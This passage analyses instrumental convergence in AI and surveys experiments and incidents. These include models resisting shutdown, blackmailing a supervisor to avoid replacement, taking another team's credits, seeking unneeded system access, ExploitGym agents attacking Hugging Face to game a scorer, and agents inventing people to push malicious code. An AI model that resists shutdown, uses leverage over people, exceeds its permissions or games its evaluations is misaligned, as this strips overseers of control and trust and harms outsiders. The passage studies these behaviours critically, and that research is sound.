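Ngo expects customers to add some pressure in the same direction. A system that can find its own ways to achieve a broad goal is more valuable than one that only answers questions, and a company that wants an AI chief executive will need one that pursues results years away. Training many AIs against one another might also reward those that plan further ahead. Goals can also extend beyond the conditions that produced them. Some people now devote their lives to what happens centuries from now, although evolution never selected humans for caring about it.

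Competition favours the traits that get a system selected, and ambition isn't always one of them. A company that buys AI systems to handle its accounts will prefer one that doesn't move the money elsewhere. A tendency to acquire computing power would help an AI that owned what it acquired, but would get another AI deleted. So to predict what competition will favour, we have to know who chooses between the systems and what they can observe.

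### The same agent in different situations

Bostrom's thesis covers situations as well as goals, and Grace suggests considering the two separately. In her example, a warehouse full of corn is useful for almost any goal, but only in situations where its owner eats corn and fears an apocalypse, or can trade it. A world of resources converted into computing hardware would be extremely valuable in a wide range of situations, but more so to an agent that doesn't especially value the natural environment.

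An AI's behaviour may depend as much on whether it is more powerful than everybody else combined as on its goals. The table compares such an AI with one that has the same goals but operates among many others, under enforced laws.

| Subgoal | One dominant AI | One of many AIs under law and trade |
|---|---|---|
| More resources | Take them | Earn or buy them, unless theft is safe enough |
| Staying in existence | Make sure nobody can switch it off | Remain worth running, or hide |
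| Keeping its goals | Guard its own code | Perhaps adopt goals that others will trust |
| A good reputation | Little use | Needed for nearly everything |

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea in the third row. They argue that an artificial general intelligence might have an instrumental reason to change its own utility function so that it could bargain, make promises and threats, or resist blackmail more effectively. This would influence other agents only if they could at least partly observe the function. In a highly competitive environment, such AIs might end up with nearly the same utility function, whatever they originally wanted. It would then be wrong to predict that each would preserve its final goals, and what they wanted would depend largely on the agents around them.

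Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a world with many superintelligences would be safer for humans. They expect a superintelligence to want to share the universe with as few others as possible, and to prefer plans in which other agents make few of the important decisions. If several superintelligences formed a coalition and divided the available resources, they would have the same reason to keep newcomers out. This is a good argument against expecting AIs to protect humans merely by keeping one another in check. It is less relevant to AIs that still rely on humans for electricity and customers, which would lose something by excluding people. How long AIs will rely on humans depends on technology and institutions, and can't be predicted from a list of subgoals.

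Grace asks about a substantial range of situations, but for some purposes a tiny range is enough. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day, and in ten of them it could seize computers unnoticed. If it behaves well in the other 999,990, it behaves well in nearly all situations, but its operators still need to know how it behaves in those ten.

### Whether the task itself is dangerous

If the danger came from the task, we might not need to know what the AI wants. Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that the danger is "in the task itself". He asks us to imagine picking a plan at random from all those that could be written in a formal language, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as software that reproduces a human brain and runs fast. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even if its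 author didn't hate people.

The weighting helps explain why he expects this. In one common scheme, each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight. If describing how to keep people safe adds 20 bits to a plan, the longer version has about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. If both versions succeed, a random draw will nearly always produce the one without the safety measures.

Turner calls this idea success-conditioned convergence and distinguishes it from instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most *goals*. Success-conditioned convergence is the claim that most *plans* that achieve one particular hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Either could be true without the other. For example, most goals might be easy to achieve safely even if most plans for one very hard project were deadly.

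Turner argues that Bensinger's version depends on what AI systems are like, even though it seems not to. An AI won't choose at random from all the plans that could be written, so anyone making the argument has to say how the AI thinks of plans and picks one. Turner calls this the AI's psychology, which includes anything that affects how the AI computes its next action. Drawing plans at random, weighted by length, is one assumption about that psychology. Given the same task, an AI that hates lying will settle on a different plan from an AI that hates people.

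Turner accepts that the world limits which plans can work. Suppose the best dangerous plan has a 0.90 chance of success and the best safe plan has a 0.60 chance. The 0.30 difference is called the alignment tax, meaning what an AI gives up by being safe. An AI that only maximizes its chance of success will choose the dangerous plan. An AI that rejects any plan that would kill people will choose the safe one and succeed less often. The world determines the size of the tax, but whether an AI accepts it depends on how that AI chooses between plans.

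In an extreme case, the task alone could make an AI dangerous. There is no safe way to torture everyone forever, so any AI that succeeds at this will have done something terrible. Building a fast copy of a human brain doesn't seem to be that kind of task, and Turner doesn't think Bensinger believes it is. At the other extreme, if safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from the AI's psychology.

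Instrumental convergence depends on an agent's psychology in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems, for instance, apply only to agents that we can retarget. Turner therefore rejects the claim that instrumental convergence is simply a fact about reality.

He says a weaker claim might still be true, that optimising an AI hard for success tends to produce a psychology that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This is a claim about training, so the rewards matter. If developers reward only results, and dangerous shortcuts often produce results, an AI may learn to take the shortcuts. If they can also detect and penalise the shortcuts, it may learn either to avoid them or to hide them. An AI that learned from human writing would also start with plans like the ones people write, which usually assume that nobody should die. It would have to go beyond those plans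 for a project that no human knows how to carry out. Bensinger's random draw would be a good model of what it did next only if it no longer cared about anything except whether a plan would work.

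## What AI systems have done so far

Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems pursue convergent subgoals, because the answer depends on how real systems choose their plans. Since 2025, researchers have given tasks and tools to language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text) and counted how often the models resist shutdown, take resources without permission, or deceive people. The rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, its instructions and its other options.

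### What a test of convergence has to do

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model will resist shutdown whatever its goal. They could put it on the same computer, send it the same shutdown notice, and change only its goal, so that it translates a poem in one run, sorts invoices in another and looks for prime numbers in a third. If it resisted under nearly every goal, that would be direct evidence of convergence. Such a test has to meet four conditions:

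1. The researchers vary the final goal and hold the situation fixed. They should include some goals that survival doesn't help with, such as sending a single email.
2. The model has real alternatives, including harmless ones that work reasonably well.
3. There is a baseline, which shows how often the model does the same thing when it has nothing to gain by it.
4. The prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour, even by implication.

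The first condition is hard to meet with a language model. Researchers can change the task in the prompt, but training may also have given the model other goals, such as pleasing the user. If a model's only final goal is to please the user, translating a poem and sorting invoices are both means to that goal, and researchers would still be testing only one final goal however many tasks they assigned. None of the experiments below meets all four conditions.

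### Requests to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to shutdown requests in the middle of a task. They took recordings of AI agents fixing software bugs and carrying out command-line tasks, and of developers working with an AI. They cut each recording off at one of ten points and added one of six shutdown requests. The model could then stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator.

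Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on the bug fixes, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

Few of these failures look like attempts to survive. On the bug fixes and command-line tasks, most of the non-compliant models issued the next command. A separate AI model sorted the reasons they gave. On the command-line tasks, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, 22% put the task first, and 5% said the work was nearly finished. Only the last two are instrumental reasons to keep running, and models gave one of them in about 1% of all command-line tests. Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason doesn't establish a motive.

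Before they added the signature check, they had tested the same requests without it. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models would read during a task, where the right response was to ignore the request and carry on. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
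|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's rate of non-compliance with shutdown requests was 0% with the signature check and 23% without it, although staying on was equally useful to it in both cases. The difference probably has more to do with whom the model trusts than with how strongly it tends to keep itself running. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very obedient in the second column, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests, so a stranger could have switched it off.

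One of the six requests told the model that the team had cancelled its task and would not use its changes. If a model keeps running only to finish its task, cancelling the task should remove its reason to continue. This request did produce the least non-compliance in all three settings. But in the earlier runs without the signature check, the lowest rates came from a request that mentioned a human overseer, so the wording of a request may matter as much as whether the model still has a task to finish.

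This test nearly meets the first condition, since it uses 150 different tasks and sessions. But they all involve software, and the surroundings change along with the task. It also has no goals for which stopping early would be just as good as carrying on.

Palisade Research found much higher rates in the best-known shutdown experiment. As Thorstad describes it, the researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) still answered later problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers also told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over "literally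 any other instruction".

Thorstad notes that this was a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the instructions had been ambiguous, because they told the models both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown. The researchers told three models clearly how to comply and that shutdown took priority. None of the models resisted, even when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. The models also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers.

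These results are good evidence that the models do not value survival for its own sake enough to disobey clear instructions. But Omohundro's chess robot does not value survival for its own sake either, and it would have no reason to protect itself after its last game. A model that avoids shutdown until it has handed in its answers, and then shuts down without resisting, behaves as Omohundro would expect. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, similarly attributes such behaviour to systems with tools and situational awareness pursuing their goals, not to a survival instinct.

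The maths experiment doesn't meet the fourth condition. The user had asked for the answers, so a model might have taken this to mean that it should get past the shutdown. Clearer instructions would change the behaviour both of a model that had misinterpreted the user and of one that had a goal of finishing but gave more weight to obeying, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. It does suggest that any instrumental reason these models had to stay on was usually weak enough for a sentence or two of instructions to outweigh.

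### Making a shortcut useful or useless

Researchers can test whether a model does something *because* it is useful by changing how useful it is. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven tasks like those of a remote office worker. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of credits. The model can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

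The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The researchers ran eight versions of every task, with 210 runs of each version. Five of them show what made the difference:

| Version of the task | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The rules allow the shortcut | 8.1% |
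| The rules allow the shortcut, but it wouldn't help | 0.5% |
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure is blocked | 17.6% |

The third and fourth versions differ only in whether the shortcut helps, so the fourth provides the baseline that most experiments lack. The drop from 8.1% to 0.5% is some of the best evidence so far that models take such shortcuts for instrumental reasons.

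The last version shows how much the alternatives matter. Blocking the official procedure removes the best alternative to taking another team's credits, without making those credits more useful. In Shulman's inequality, this is like lowering *C*, the value of cooperating. Models that took the shortcut had usually tried the official procedure first. But in more than four-fifths of the blocked runs, the models didn't take the shortcut. GPT-5.5, for example, reported that it was still short of credits and left the task unfinished.

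Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks account for 73. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

The experiment also doesn't meet the first condition, because each task has its own shortcut. A model with a budget problem can take credits, and a model on a machine about to shut down can tamper with the controls. To test convergence, the researchers would have to offer the *same* credits to models with many different goals and see how many took them.

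*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models took more power than they needed. Seven models did routine work on a Linux computer, such as creating a user account or finding out which program was using the most processing power. An AI judge looked for unnecessary actions, such as a model giving itself permanent access to the machine. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, Azarm and colleagues estimated each model's rate at between 0% and 5.6%.

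To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers explicitly instructed one model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. Some of the remaining cases may still be errors by the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it often finished one job and started the next one in the queue without waiting for instructions. The researchers think confusion explains at least some of this behaviour, though it could also be read as seeking more autonomy.

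Half of each model's runs also included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The average rate of power-seeking before correction was 1.0% with this threat alone and 2.0% without it, so the threat didn't increase power-seeking overall. But when Claude Opus 4.6 scored just below 70%, it went back to tasks it had failed and tried to fix them, openly giving the threshold as its reason. This is a form of self-preservation, but an employer might welcome it.

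The low rates in this experiment are only weak evidence against Bostrom's thesis. The researchers chose tasks that a model could finish without any extra power, so even an agent that compared all its options carefully would have had little reason to seek more. The results for difficult tasks are more informative. Models showed power-seeking in 8.7% of the tasks where they took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those they finished in five turns or fewer. As with the blocked office tasks, the rate was higher when the ordinary approach wasn't working.

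### Threats of replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, a model reads a fictional company's emails. In the case Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

To test whether this happened because the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans, Anthropic's researchers gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have the same goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some outputs expressed distrust of what the emails said about the replacement, and others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical.

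People often treat the version without a goal conflict as the most alarming, but it also fits the theory least well. An agent that wants to survive only so that someone will keep working towards its goal has no reason to resist being replaced by a better agent with the same goal. If the model believed what it read, it either valued its own survival for some other reason or was acting out a story in which an AI fights for its life. If it didn't believe what it read, its behaviour fits the theory. This version therefore can't show that survival was an instrumental goal, although it does show that removing the goal conflict isn't enough to prevent blackmail.

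Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the models in Anthropic's study behaved differently when the cues about whether the scenario was a test changed. They also warn that a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a character instead of showing how it would behave in ordinary use. The scenario's emails about an affair make this more likely, because a fictional character who discovers such a secret usually uses it.

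*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a less dramatic test by Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model must decide whether to replace one AI system with another. The model is the current system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation if the model invents difficulties with switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same difficulties when it would take over. Swapping the roles provides a good baseline because the facts about the two systems stay the same, but it doesn't vary the model's final goal.

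Fortune (2026) reports on research at the University of California in which models acted to keep other AI models running, and did so more often when they knew about other models in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the way humans protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either is right, the models had no instrumental reason to protect the others, and a survey that counted only outcomes would wrongly count their behaviour as convergence.

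### What reinforcement learning does to the rate

The theorems about reward functions suggest that reinforcement learning might encourage instrumental goals, because it trains a system to get results. Yufei He and colleagues investigated this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 scenarios about behaviors such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and pretending to be aligned.

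*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied this benchmark to 16 versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved during successive stages of its training. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning. By its judgment, 25% of responses did after the model had learned from example answers, and 38% did after it had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The developers then rewarded the model for solving problems whose answers a computer could check. The rate rose to 46% by about the 200th step of this stage, but fell to 12% by the end.

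Only the fall seems fairly secure. Between the first version and the last, the model stopped giving such responses in 13 scenarios and started giving them in three. The abstract and the main text give different *p*-values, but all lie between 0.009 and 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The peak is more doubtful, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at that point. In preliminary results for a larger model in the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22%.

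The last version had the lowest rate, which is evidence that training for results does not always strengthen instrumental goals. But the rewards were for correct answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and programming, and the researchers suggest that such training may narrow a model's behaviour to the kinds of reasoning that earn rewards. Training an agent to run a company for a year might have a different effect.

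The benchmark meets few of the four conditions. Both the goal and the situation change between scenarios, and the researchers classed the wording of 41 of the 76 prompts as overtly harmful. The model also only has to write about what it would do, so it never has to give anything up. As the researchers acknowledge, instrumental reasoning in a response doesn't show that the model has a corresponding goal.

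Weaknesses like these are common. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability. They found no strong grounds in any of the studies to expect the same behaviour in real use. They chose the studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

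### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real targets during tests of their hacking skills. These incidents avoid one weakness of the experiments, because nobody had designed a scenario to see whether the agents would misbehave. However, the tests included no planned comparison.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It relied heavily on AI agents for this work and describes them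 as often unreliable.

Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had problems that, by mistake, had no solution, and were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents took part in experiments that might make them fail their own problems but would produce information for the group.

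The agents also thought the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI never implemented such a check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. Someone who knew exactly what the agents wanted and how the scorer worked would therefore not have predicted the attack unless she also knew about their mistaken belief.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered the second incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project.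 The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

AISI says that the agents took these actions to complete the task. It had given them internet access on purpose, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its instructions. The blocked office tasks were similar, but the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents did the same thing in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

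Neither incident meets the first condition, because every agent was trying to pass a hacking test. Both incidents only partly meet the fourth. Nobody asked the agents to attack outsiders, but their task was to hack into something, and an agent with that task is more likely to try hacking elsewhere than one that is sorting invoices.

### Why a rate per run is not a rate across goals

AISI's 10 runs out of 122 come to 8.2%. This percentage doesn't show what share of the goals we might give AI agents would lead them to break the rules to gain an advantage.

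If an experiment gives agents only a hacking goal and they break rules in 8% of runs, the result doesn't show whether other goals would also lead to rule-breaking. Ninety-nine other goals might each lead to it just as often, or might never lead to it. Repeating the experiment ten thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the 8%, but would not distinguish between these possibilities.

Even an experiment that used all hundred goals could mislead us if it reported only the average rate of rule-breaking. An average of 8% could mean that every goal led to rule-breaking 8% of the time, or that eight goals always led to it and the rest never did. The tendency is very general but weak in the first case, and strong but confined to a few goals in the second. Grace asked for both generality and strength, which an average over runs combines into one number.

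Researchers can avoid this by reporting a separate rate for each goal. Biyani and colleagues partly treat the task as the unit of analysis. They ran 3,000 tests on each model in each setting, but these came from only 50 tasks or sessions, and a model that ignores one request during a task may well ignore the next. They therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks rather than single responses.

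The runs in these incidents also weren't independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging plans, so counting them as 700 separate decisions would be misleading. AISI's 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and other material left by an earlier one. We also can't work out how common the Hugging Face behaviour was without a comparison group. The 700 agents would be 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, but 1.4% if it launched 50,000. Even the total would be a poor comparison, because many of the other agents presumably had problems they could solve and so had less reason to cheat.

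A rate per run is still useful to whoever runs the agents. If a company interrupts its agents 10,000 times a month and they ignore 1.4% of the interruptions, it should expect about 140 failures a month, whatever the cause. This forecast holds only if next month's tasks, models and instructions are much like last month's, and people wanted the convergence thesis for cases where they couldn't rely on that similarity.

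### Which motives Omohundro and Bostrom foresaw

We can also compare the motives that researchers have observed with the two original lists.

| What the AI systems seemed to want | Where | Entry on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| To keep running until they finished a task | Shutdown tests | Self-preservation |
| More credits or computing time | Office tasks | Resource acquisition |
| A passing score without a real success | Hugging Face attack | Omohundro describes it as something an agent would guard against |
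| To help other agents, at some risk to their own task | Hugging Face attack | None |
| To keep another model running | University of California study | None |
| Proof that an instruction was genuine | Shutdown tests, routine computer work | None, unless it counts as protecting one's goals |

The first two rows are successes for Omohundro and Bostrom. As far as the studies report, nobody trained these models specifically to avoid shutdown or take another team's credits, and both authors predicted such behaviour years before the models existed. Neither said how often to expect it in systems as limited as these, so the low rates don't count against them, and higher rates wouldn't have been much more of a success.

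Omohundro was partly right about the third row. He knew that a system might tamper with its own measure of success, but he expected advanced systems to protect the measure because they would care about real success. The ExploitGym agents worked hard to corrupt it. This makes sense if their goal was the score, and many of them had a problem on which real success was impossible.

Neither list includes cooperation between agents, although it was important in the Hugging Face attack. Grace's suggestion that an agent might get other agents to work towards its goals comes closer, but it doesn't quite fit an agent that risks failing its own problem so that others can learn from the result. An agent would need to expect something in return for taking that risk, unless it cared about the whole group's scores.

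The result in the last row is hard to classify. In the experiment with routine work, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of security alerts telling it to abandon a task. The alerts contained the correct code, but the model took them for attempts to trick it. Azarm and colleagues call this resistance to goal modification and exclude it from their figures for power-seeking. Someone who wanted to confirm Bostrom's list could count it as goal-content integrity. But developers also want their models to ignore impostors, and the model may have been trying to do what its real operators wanted.

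The attack on Hugging Face can be interpreted in even more ways. The agents wanted information about the scorer, which we could call a resource. We could also call getting it cognitive enhancement, since knowing more helps an agent make better decisions, or technological perfection, since the agents were looking for a better way to cheat. Later lists are even broader. *Institutional AI* (2026), for example, describes a list of power-seeking behaviours that includes hacking, acquiring resources, resisting shutdown, deception and manipulation. Almost any serious misconduct by an AI agent would fit at least one of these descriptions, so it is hardly surprising that both incidents do.

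Biyani and colleagues measured how often models ignored a shutdown request at different points in a task. On bug fixes, the rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% late in the task. This seems to fit the theory of convergent instrumental goals, because an agent that has almost finished needs only a little more time to achieve its goal. On command-line tasks, the rate peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. This also seems to fit, because an agent that is shut down earlier would leave more of its work undone. Nobody could have predicted from the word "self-preservation" which pattern would appear in which setting.
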